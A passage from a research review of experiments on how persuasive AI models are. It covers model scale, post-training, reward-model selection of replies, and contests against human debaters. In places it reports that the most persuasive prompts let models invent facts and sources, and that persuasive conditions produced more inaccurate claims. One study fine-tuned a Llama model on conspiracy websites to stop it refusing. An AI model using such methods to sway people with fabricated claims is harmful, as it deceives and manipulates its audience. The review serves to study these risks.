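The benefit of model size also varied widely across the ten issues. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 pp between issues, so a tenfold increase in model size adds about 0.9 pp on an issue one standard deviation below the mean and 4.9 pp on one that far above it. On affirmative action, messages had little effect and larger models did hardly any better. On privatising veterans' healthcare, both the effects and the gains from size were much greater. Persuasion may reach its limit sooner on some topics. Alternatively, a larger model may improve on a smaller one by a similar proportion on every issue, which adds fewer points where all messages have little effect. The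 team leaves both explanations open.

The experiment also tested only general-purpose models with simple prompts. The team puts the ceiling at about 12 percentage points and says it could be higher for models trained to persuade. The team thought it unlikely that the two companies had deliberately made their models less persuasive, because both models wrote every political message requested, and because persuasion is so close to ordinary good writing that suppressing it would probably harm the models' other abilities. The participants leaned liberal, Democratic and female, which may have raised or lowered all the effects together but probably had little effect on the slope.

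The team softened its language between the two versions. The preprint's title announced a "log scaling law", and according to its abstract, task completion appeared to account for the larger models' advantage. In the PNAS version, the team dropped the law from the title, called task completion a "potential mediator", and wrote that further scaling "may not much increase" persuasiveness. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, still used firmer language, announcing the paper under a headline about "hitting the ceiling" of what a single message can do.

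### Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a smaller comparison in April 2024, two months before the preprint. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and a claim against each. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length using four prompts. The 3,832 participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again.

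Each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last, among both small and large models. Claude 3 Opus, the newest large model, came closest to the human writers. The human arguments were the most persuasive on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Anthropic described this as a general scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable.

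The comparison is weaker evidence about size than the 24-model experiment, because the generations differed in training as well as scale and Anthropic did not state how large any of the models were. The human writers were not experts in persuasion. The control was also weak. It used arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and the ratings barely moved. That rules out careless answering, but it can't show how far people shift their rating on an open question just because the researchers seem to expect it. Anthropic itself noted that some participants may have felt pressed to report a change.

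In a result that has held up, the most persuasive of the four prompts allowed the model to invent facts and sources, and logic and evidence worked better than appeals to emotion and rhetoric. The presence of evidence mattered more than its accuracy.

### Newer models, but no repetition

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 24-model experiment with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, noted that the experiment's most advanced models dated from 2024 and that it was unclear whether newer ones would be more persuasive. Their own experiments tested chatbots rather than single texts. In conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a slope of about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI has tested written arguments from several of its models, but it scored them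 by percentile against human writers, so its results don't give a slope in percentage points.

Experiments published since 2024 vary the training or test a single model. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) trained small models on pairs of tweets that had the same author and similar content but very different numbers of likes. On the study's automated benchmark, these models beat models 13 to 100 times their size, including GPT-4. Likes are a poor measure of changed opinions, though, and Anthropic had earlier found that models' ratings of persuasiveness did not correlate well with people's.

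*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* measured the opinions of 835 participants. The researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused some requests to be more persuasive. They then trained it on the arguments that Anthropic had released from its own experiment, which made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03. GPT-4 texts tailored to each reader were no more persuasive than a neutral sentence.

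That last result is hard to reconcile with the 24-model experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the most persuasive messages. The small sample may explain the difference. With about 167 people in each group, the confidence interval around a difference extends roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect from GPT-4. The evidence for a gain from training is stronger. It suggests that training a small model on persuasive text can increase persuasiveness as much as making the model much larger, though it doesn't show how much size adds.

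*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared social media posts written for charities by a newer model, GPT-4.5, and by people. Participants read the posts and could then donate part of a 10-cent bonus. The model's appeals outperformed the human ones. The human writers in the first experiment had an academic background in behavioural science. Those in the second were laypeople, who were paid more if their posts raised more money. This is a better result against humans than the 2024 tie, but the task, the human writers and the model had all changed. Because the study tested only one model, it cannot show whether size played any part.

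A repeat of the experiment could now better test the largest models, where the original was weakest. Developers have since released open models with several hundred billion parameters, so researchers could use known sizes instead of guesses and give every model the same training. To distinguish a plateau from logarithmic growth, they would also need far more than 350 readers for each small model, and a message score that keeps rising after messages are coherent and on topic.

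## Experiments with conversations

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a person's objections, and it holds their attention for several more minutes. The largest experiment on this kind of persuasion is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, measured how persuasion in conversation rises with compute and compared that with what a developer can gain without making a model larger.

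The study consists of three online experiments with British adults, run from December 2024 to May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined, and 42,357 different people took part. The first experiment compared 13 models on ten issues from opinion polls. Later conversations covered 697 more positions, drawn from polling topics and GPT-4o's suggestions and balanced between left and right. In each conversation the model used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment. The main results stayed the same when the team assumed that none of these people had changed their minds.

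### Conversations against single messages

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved its readers by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43). For GPT-4.5, the message was worth 6.9 pp and the conversation 3.60 pp more (2.55 to 4.65). Talking to the model was therefore about half as effective again as reading its message. (The paper gives 41% for GPT-4o, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

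This doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself persuades. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word text takes about one minute to read, so the model also had time to say much more. The experiments didn't include a static text as long as a conversation, which would have separated the two explanations.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from conversation. The two experiments, run in May 2024 with about 3,700 Americans, covered immigration and controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against whatever position the participant held. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to their survey answers. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons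 for changing. The control group read or chatted about board games. Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the conversations did no better than the generic message.

The gain from conversation may have been too small to detect. If a message has an effect of 3 pp and a conversation's effect is 50% larger, the gain is 1.5 pp. That is about the smallest difference the experiments could reliably detect with some 300 people in each group. But the single messages did as well as the conversations, and sometimes better, so low precision is probably not the whole explanation.

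The instructions probably mattered too. In the direct conversations, Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to imitate ordinary citizens' attempts at persuasion. In the motivational interviews, which were often the least persuasive treatment, they forbade it to introduce new arguments. The team had GPT-4o sum up the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries for messages and conversations largely overlapped. So their conversations made much the same case as the messages, spread over six turns, whereas many of the British conversations kept adding facts. Many Americans also have firm views on immigration and schools, which leaves any format less room to persuade them.

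The British study is much larger, and its two models gave similar gains. Conversation probably persuades more than a short message, at least when the model uses the extra turns to say something new.

### What more compute added

To measure the slope, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 17 models without special training in persuasion. Ten were open models the team had tuned for chat on the same 100,000 conversations. Their developers had post-trained the other seven, which included GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the two versions of GPT-4o. Estimated pre-training compute ran from 7 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, a 64,000-fold range. The table gives the slopes of the logarithmic lines the team fitted.

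| Models | Number | Gain per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Tuned by the team, all alike | 10 | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Tuned by their developers | 7 | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the cleanest evidence that scale makes a conversational model more persuasive, because the models in it differ mainly in size and training text. The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) moved people by 1.2 pp, and the largest (405 billion) moved them by 8.7 pp.

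The interval in the bottom row is too wide to show a plateau among the strongest models. The data fit a flat line, and they just about fit a slope as steep as the one in the middle row. The estimate uses only seven models, and the compute figures for most of them are outside guesses. A direct test found that the slopes in the two rows differ by 1.39 pp, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.11 to 2.72. Among commercial models, then, size does little to predict which is more persuasive. That could be because scale has stopped helping, or because differences in post-training hide its effect.

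The ten uniformly tuned models are a better test of levelling off. The team compared a straight line with a flexible curve by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The curve predicted somewhat better, by nearly two standard errors, but the team kept the line because the difference was not significant. The individual results suggest that the curve bends near the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Persuasion rose by about 3.1 pp per tenfold increase in compute from the 0.5-billion Qwen model to the 7-billion one, and by about 1.4 pp from there to the 405-billion Llama model. Each model's estimated effect is uncertain by up to about 1 pp either way, and ten noisy points can easily appear to follow a curve, so these results only hint at diminishing gains. Even if the gains were shrinking, they had not stopped at the top of the range.

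The published slopes don't support the team's suggestion that conversation may benefit more from scale than static messages do. The conversational slope of 1.83 pp converts to roughly 2.3 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 2.9 pp (1.5 to 4.3) in the single-message experiment. The two experiments used different countries, issues and model sizes, so the comparison shows only that the slopes look similar.

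Post-training can outweigh a large difference in scale. The study includes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model with 72 billion parameters, one with the team's chat tuning and one with Alibaba's own. Their pre-training was identical, but the first moved people by 6.3 pp and the second by 8.7 pp. At 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 20 times as much.

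The study's best-known example is GPT-4o, whose March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 one. The fitted line predicts a gain of only 1.59 pp from ten times the compute of the largest current models and 3.19 pp from a hundred times, so the paper concludes that one round of post-training added more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in scale would. This is slightly too strong, because the 3.50 pp figure pools the ordinary versions with versions that had extra help from a persuasion-trained model. Between the ordinary versions alone, the difference was 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99), about the same as the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase. The comparison still suggests that post-training can add as much persuasiveness as a very large increase in scale, provided that the two versions share the same pre-training, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

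### Choosing among candidate replies

OpenAI presumably did not tune GPT-4o to change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two methods of training models for persuasion.

In the simpler method, the team trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. The team built this by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The persuading model's own parameters did not change.

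| Persuasive effect (pp) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 pp and imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.26 pp. With the reward model, the small Llama did better than the plain Llama with 50 times as many parameters and matched the August 2024 GPT-4o, which scored about 8.5 pp in the same experiment.

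This is the study's strongest evidence that a persuader doesn't need to be large, but the judge that chose the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so every turn still relied on a large model. The study didn't test whether a small judge would choose as well. Someone could run the small Llama on a laptop, but the rest of the system would require access to a model the size of GPT-4o, or a smaller judge that nobody has yet shown to work.

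Imitation did poorly here, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found that it brought nearly all of the gain for written texts. The models' starting points may explain the difference. That experiment began with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites and had a lot to learn from good examples. The Llama models had already learned to hold a conversation from 100,000 examples, so 9,000 more may have taught them little.

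For models that companies had tuned themselves, the reward model added much less, 0.63 pp on average over a baseline of 9.8 pp. The team attributes this to these models writing more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If the reward model always picked the best draft, and the whole conversation were one choice among 12 drafts, the chosen draft would be on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. That would add 2.3 pp if the drafts' effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 pp, but only 0.65 pp if it were 0.4 pp. Company post-training that makes a model reliable would reduce the spread in this way.

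The results for single models give no sign of another possible explanation, that commercial models are already near the limit of how far a conversation can move people. In the third experiment, the two most persuasive models gained the most from the reward model, 1.3 pp for GPT-4.5 and 1.0 pp for the newer GPT-4o, while Grok-3 gained 0.6 pp and the older GPT-4o 0.3 pp. The gains are too imprecise to rank with confidence, but if the models were near a limit, the most persuasive ones should have gained the least. The judge chose only among replies that followed the same strategy, and the team thinks a freer choice would add more.

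### Claim count as the mechanism

The team attributes most of these gains to more persuasive models giving people more information. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation and compared the eight randomly assigned strategies. These are the results of the third experiment, which used the most capable models.

| Strategy in the instructions | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to the basic instruction |
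|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 pp |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 pp |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 pp |
| Show that similar people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 pp |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 pp |
| "Be as persuasive as possible" (basic) | 4.3 | 0 |
| Draw out and listen to the person's views first | 2.4 | −3.5 pp |
| Appeal to the person's own moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 pp |

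Across all three experiments, strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, though the interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 percentage points (0.23 to 0.38). The team estimates that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had tuned. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

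Because the software assigned the strategies at random, the strategies caused the differences in persuasion. It is less certain that the number of claims caused them, because an instruction to give evidence also changes an argument's tone, length and order, and nobody randomly varied the number of claims while holding the rest fixed. The table also has an exception, in which models that showed that similar people agree made almost as many claims as models that debated, but were about 2 pp less persuasive. A claim that 60% of people support a policy is as checkable as a claim about its cost, but apparently does less to change minds.

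The slope of 0.30 pp per claim also fits some of the study's results badly. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 pp of the observed 2.32 pp gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing claims that suited the person. For the information strategy, the slope predicts too large a gain. In the third experiment, this strategy led to 17.5 more claims than the basic instruction, which should have added 5.2 pp, but the gain was 2.8 pp. In the earlier conversations, about six extra claims had added about 2 pp. The models differed between experiments, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that adding claims has diminishing returns, much as adding compute does.

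Chen and colleagues tested the same information instruction on newer models and got a different result. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 American participants and covered two issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. A typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote over 600 words and the participant wrote 68. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so the numbers below are not comparable with the percentage points above.

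| Model | Extra people per 100 on the chatbot's side, plain instruction | With information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

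Averaged over all models, the information instruction made no difference. Chen and colleagues describe it as helping Claude and Grok and harming GPT, but the gains for Claude and Grok are well within what chance could produce. The evidence for a loss with OpenAI's models is stronger. The loss appeared in both experiments, and for GPT-4.1, where the estimates are precise, it was more than twice its standard error.

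To find out why, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read 4,790 of the conversations and rate, from 1 to 5, how prominently the chatbot used each of ten strategies. Use of sources and numbers had no measurable relation to how far people moved. Urging the person to act, for example by calling a state representative, had the strongest relation, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it had only the plain instruction. These ratings can't settle what caused the change, though, because a chatbot may well suggest calling a representative only once the person has started to agree.

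This weakens the claim-count account but doesn't refute it. A rating from 1 to 5 measures the number of claims only roughly, since eight cited figures and twenty could both earn a 5. Two heavily debated American issues are also a poor test of the effect of new information, because people may already know the main facts. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues also traced AI's advantage over human experts to the amount of information it could deliver. But in the Science study, the instruction to give evidence made AI 27% more persuasive than the basic one did, and it seemed to work generally. It now seems to work for some models and issues and backfire for others.

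### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate too. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. As a check, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the check doesn't cover the later models that were less accurate.

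Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, the share fell to 62%, from 78% with the other strategies. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than the older one, was also about 12.5 points less accurate. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 points, while training by imitation, which hardly made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.

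Scale was the exception: among the uniformly tuned models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern didn't hold for the commercial models. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The rate for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower.

To test whether the false claims were what persuaded people, the team told the largest Llama to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 pp lower, a difference within chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, or about one extra false claim in every four conversations if a conversation contains ten claims. That increase is too small to show much about the effect of false claims. The team got better evidence by comparing all the conditions in the study. Once they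 allowed for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing claims becomes less accurate because it eventually runs out of reliable facts and falls back on weaker material. If the later claims are weaker, that would also help explain why the persuasive gain per claim seems to fall.

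### How far scale alone would have to go

To estimate what all the methods could achieve together, the team trained a statistical model on part of the data to predict which combinations of AI model, strategy, personalisation and post-training persuade most. They used it to pick the 500 conversations in the rest of the data with the highest predicted effect, then measured how far those participants had moved. Choosing conversations by predicted rather than measured effect keeps chance results from inflating the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp. The 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or almost seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

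The paper puts the persuasive effect of current frontier models at 10.6 pp. Scale alone would have to add the remaining 5.3 pp at 1.59 pp per tenfold increase:

5.3 / 1.59 ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude,

or about 2,200 times as much compute. Starting from Grok-3, the largest model in the study, that means a training run of about 10³⁰ operations. The methods in the study reached the same effect with models that already existed.

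This calculation illustrates the difference between the two routes but is a poor forecast. The required increase is about 300-fold if the true slope is at the upper end of its interval and about 90,000-fold if it is at the lower end. With the slope for company-tuned models, 0.32 pp, it exceeds 16 orders of magnitude, which is infeasible. The calculation also assumes that the trend stays linear far beyond the largest model in the data, although results for the uniformly tuned models hint at a bend within the range tested. An average over 500 conversations is uncertain by roughly 1.5 pp either way. The 15.9 pp figure is for the best combination the team tested. A larger model given the same instructions and the same reward model might go well beyond it, so the two routes can be combined.

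### Newer models

The newest model in the Science study dates from March 2025. Chen and colleagues tested models up to eight months newer and conclude that recent gains in general ability have made LLMs substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that their chatbots beat campaign advertisements, which an older model had only matched in an earlier study. They didn't test old and new models side by side.

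Their data allow a rough comparison of older and newer models, because Grok 4 took part in both experiments. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 won over 3.2 more people in every 100 than Grok 4 did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 6.0 more. Google's lead over Grok 4 rose from 1.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.9 with Gemini 3. OpenAI went from 1.0 behind with GPT-4.1 to 3.8 ahead with GPT-5. All three companies' newer models did better, which is consistent with persuasiveness still rising. But each change is uncertain by about 5 in either direction, and all three depend on the same results for Grok 4. Also, the chatbots argued only against the higher wage in August but argued both sides in November.

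General ability is clearly not enough to make a model persuasive. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 50.7% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, which was about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in November, and in August it was roughly level with GPT-4.1 in last place. The ranking at the top depends on the instructions. Claude came first when Chen and colleagues averaged over the two instructions, but GPT-5 with the plain instruction did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the information instruction, and GPT-5 with the information instruction did worse than almost every other combination. A test with only one set of instructions can therefore place GPT-5 near the top or near the bottom.

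## Contests between AI and human persuaders

A chatbot can move opinions by several points, but a person might do as well over the same chat. To compare them, researchers have to give both the same task, topics and audience.

### Early contests

In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, a system built for competitive debate, argued for preschool subsidies in front of a live audience against Harish Natarajan, a former world finalist. Support for Project Debater's side fell from 79% to 62%, even though 58% of the audience thought it had offered the more enriching content, against 20% for Natarajan. This was one event, and a side that starts with 79% support has more supporters to lose than to gain.

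Studies comparing AI with ordinary human persuaders pointed to rough parity. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, found little difference between the two, though it appeared too early to cover many LLMs. Hölbling and colleagues found a similar result for LLMs in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli notes that the seven studies in Hölbling's meta-analysis disagreed widely. Most of the variation came from the model, the topic, and whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation. An average difference near zero can therefore include studies where AI clearly won and others where it clearly lost, and seven studies are too few to show which of the three factors matters most.

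In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why* (latest version 2026), Schoenegger and colleagues gave human persuaders a financial incentive. Participants took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader in a live chat argued for a right or wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, raising participants' scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. The quiz gave participants a reason to resist bad advice, which an opinion survey doesn't. But the AI's advantage varied with the model (the experiments also used DeepSeek v3) and with whether the advice was honest, and it shrank as the same people met the persuader again.

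Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, staged short debates in which each participant faced either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had data such as the participant's age or education, it was more persuasive than the human opponent in 64.4% of comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive (odds of 1.81 to 1). This figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not by how much, so it can't be compared with effects in percentage points.

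*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates of six turns each. Five raters judged every debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

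The 51.2% win rate is probably the share of the 500 individual judgements (256 of them), because 100 whole debates can't produce that figure. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 56%, but five people judged each debate, so the real interval is probably wider. The result is a draw with a wide margin of error. The raters were spectators deciding who had argued better, although their own opinions tended to shift towards the side they thought had won.

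### How the 2026 contests worked

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of expert humans, with four preregistered studies and 18,978 conversations. They used Prolific to recruit the 6,923 people to be persuaded, most of whom took part more than once, on different issues. In each conversation, the participant faced either one of 295 human persuaders or one of six commercial models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

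In the studies of opinion, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The software then immediately connected them to an AI, a human who was waiting online, or the control chat on a neutral subject. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. Each side had to wait for the other's reply, and participants could stop after two turns. The researchers instructed every model to give facts and evidence, the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments.

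The team recruited five classes of persuaders and gave most of them strong reasons to do well:

- Random laypeople were 132 Prolific workers on £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth, the payment scheme that Schoenegger and colleagues had used.
- Selected laypeople were 87 of the best performers in a four-round tournament, in which 1,154 Prolific workers had held 9,475 conversations over three weeks.
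- Elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They voted on which issues to use, and every other class then had to argue the same ones. They had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.
- Coached elite debaters were 43 of the same people, who came back after two four-hour sessions with a training tool.
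- Professional canvassers were 19 fundraisers from a British firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each. They earned £140 an hour and had the issues a week ahead.

The top four persuaders in each class except the random laypeople could win prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone as persuasive as AI would have earned £15. Selected laypeople averaged about £8 per conversation, debaters £8.50 and coached debaters £10.

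### How each class did

| Persuaders | Persuasive effect (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 pp (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

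AI moved people by about 13.9 percentage points, averaged over the two studies with laypeople and debaters. That is three times as much as a random layperson and about 1.4 times as much as a coached debater.

The leads in the first four rows imply an AI effect of about 12.9 pp rather than 13.9, because the team combined the studies in more than one way. AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 pp instead of 4.6 when the comparison used only the study they took part in. The lead is well above zero under either method. It appeared on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 pp, and was smaller among participants who already leaned towards the position.

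Selecting the best tenth of ordinary people raised the persuasive effect from 4.7 to 7.2 pp, about the same as for professional canvassers. Champions who had practised and done paid research scored about two points higher than those selected laypeople. Each step took far more effort than the last and added less, which is some evidence that humans are near their limit in this format. AI is well past that point, so if the limit is real, it is a limit on what people can do by typing, and audiences could still be persuaded further.

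Dropouts don't explain AI's lead. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants left before giving a final rating, and in two of the studies fewer left after talking to an AI. AI was still more persuasive when the team recalculated the comparison under the least favourable assumption about who had left. People assigned to a human also waited longer for a partner and sometimes never got one, but the team found that this hadn't affected the result.

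### Could one exceptional person beat the AI?

Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the team also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater. They counted coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates for 275 people. The highest estimate was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, 4.0 points below the AI.

That 9.9 is less informative than it looks. People held an average of only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on their class, so raw individual scores are mostly noise. The team therefore pulled each score towards the class average. This is the right way to predict how someone would do next time, but it almost inevitably removes outliers. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 people scored significantly above AI. If all 318 had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have done so by chance.

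The variation in ability within each class of persuaders is better evidence of whether any human could beat the AI. The statistical model found no differences beyond chance among the elite debaters, so the team assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, the average for all classes. At that spread, a debater would have to be many standard deviations above the rest to match the AI. Selected laypeople had the best odds, with an estimated 0.09% probability that a new member of the class would beat the AI, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 pp. These calculations assume that talent follows a bell curve, an assumption that is most doubtful for rare talents. A study with 56 debaters can't rule out that one person in ten thousand could beat the AI.

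### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying machines that beat them, and the team tried the same with the debaters. A training tool let the debaters argue with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them their earlier conversations, marked with how far each participant's opinion had moved, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

The debaters copied some of the AI's habits. Their messages grew by about 10 words, or 19%, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, or 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Still, their 9.7 pp effect is the largest of any human class.

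An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters made about 3 checkable claims per conversation before coaching and between 4 and 5 after it. Eight hours of practice moved them towards the AI's style, but they still made far fewer claims than the AI, which averaged about 37.

### Slowing the AI down

In the contest with the uncoached debaters, AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over six or seven replies, a person talking to a debater spent around ten minutes waiting and read about 350 words, while someone talking to the AI read about 1,900. The AI made more claims because it delivered more words in the same time.

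To find out whether this throughput was what made AI more persuasive, the team added a constrained AI to the study with the coached debaters. The software first held back each reply for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds, as long as the debaters had taken. It then had to make the replies shorter, which proved harder, because some models kept writing more than their instructions allowed and others less. So the team adjusted the instruction every day:

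next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average message length, p the share of the planned conversations already completed, and M the model's average length so far. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words, and after 40% of the conversations a model has averaged 60. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model obeys. Single replies could still be long or short, but the averages ended up close to the debaters'.

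At this speed and length, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unconstrained AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive than constrained AI (2.8 to 5.5). The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by roughly half as much, but the constrained AI seemed 7.5 points more human.

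The limits, if anything, slightly favoured the humans. The team had set them to match the debaters before coaching, which then taught the debaters to write longer messages, of about 61 words. The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters even though they wrote somewhat more than it did.

### Faster or better?

Given the tie, one could describe AI either as a superhuman persuader or as about as good at arguing as a champion but much faster at typing. Clark (2026), reporting the study in his newsletter *Import AI 462*, claimed in his heading that AI can "decisively" out-persuade humans, and added that humans can match it under artificial constraints.

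Whether AI persuaders are superhuman depends on what counts as the same conditions for both sides. If that means the same chat window, audience, issues and freedom to continue or stop, the AI is superhuman by a wide margin. This unconstrained figure is the right one for judging practical consequences, because people who want to change minds have no reason to slow their system to 34 words a minute. But it doesn't show that AI has better arguments than the best humans or understands its audience more deeply, and there is no sign of either when length and speed are equal.

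Comparisons across studies suggest that speed accounts for about half of AI's lead over ordinary people, and that the rest would remain if the AI were slowed down. If the constrained AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, its effect was about 9.7 pp, twice the 4.7 pp of a random layperson and nearly 3 pp above the canvassers. These comparisons are rougher than the tie between the constrained AI and the debaters, because they run across separate studies. The constrained AI also needed no preparation to match the debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about 16 paid hours preparing.

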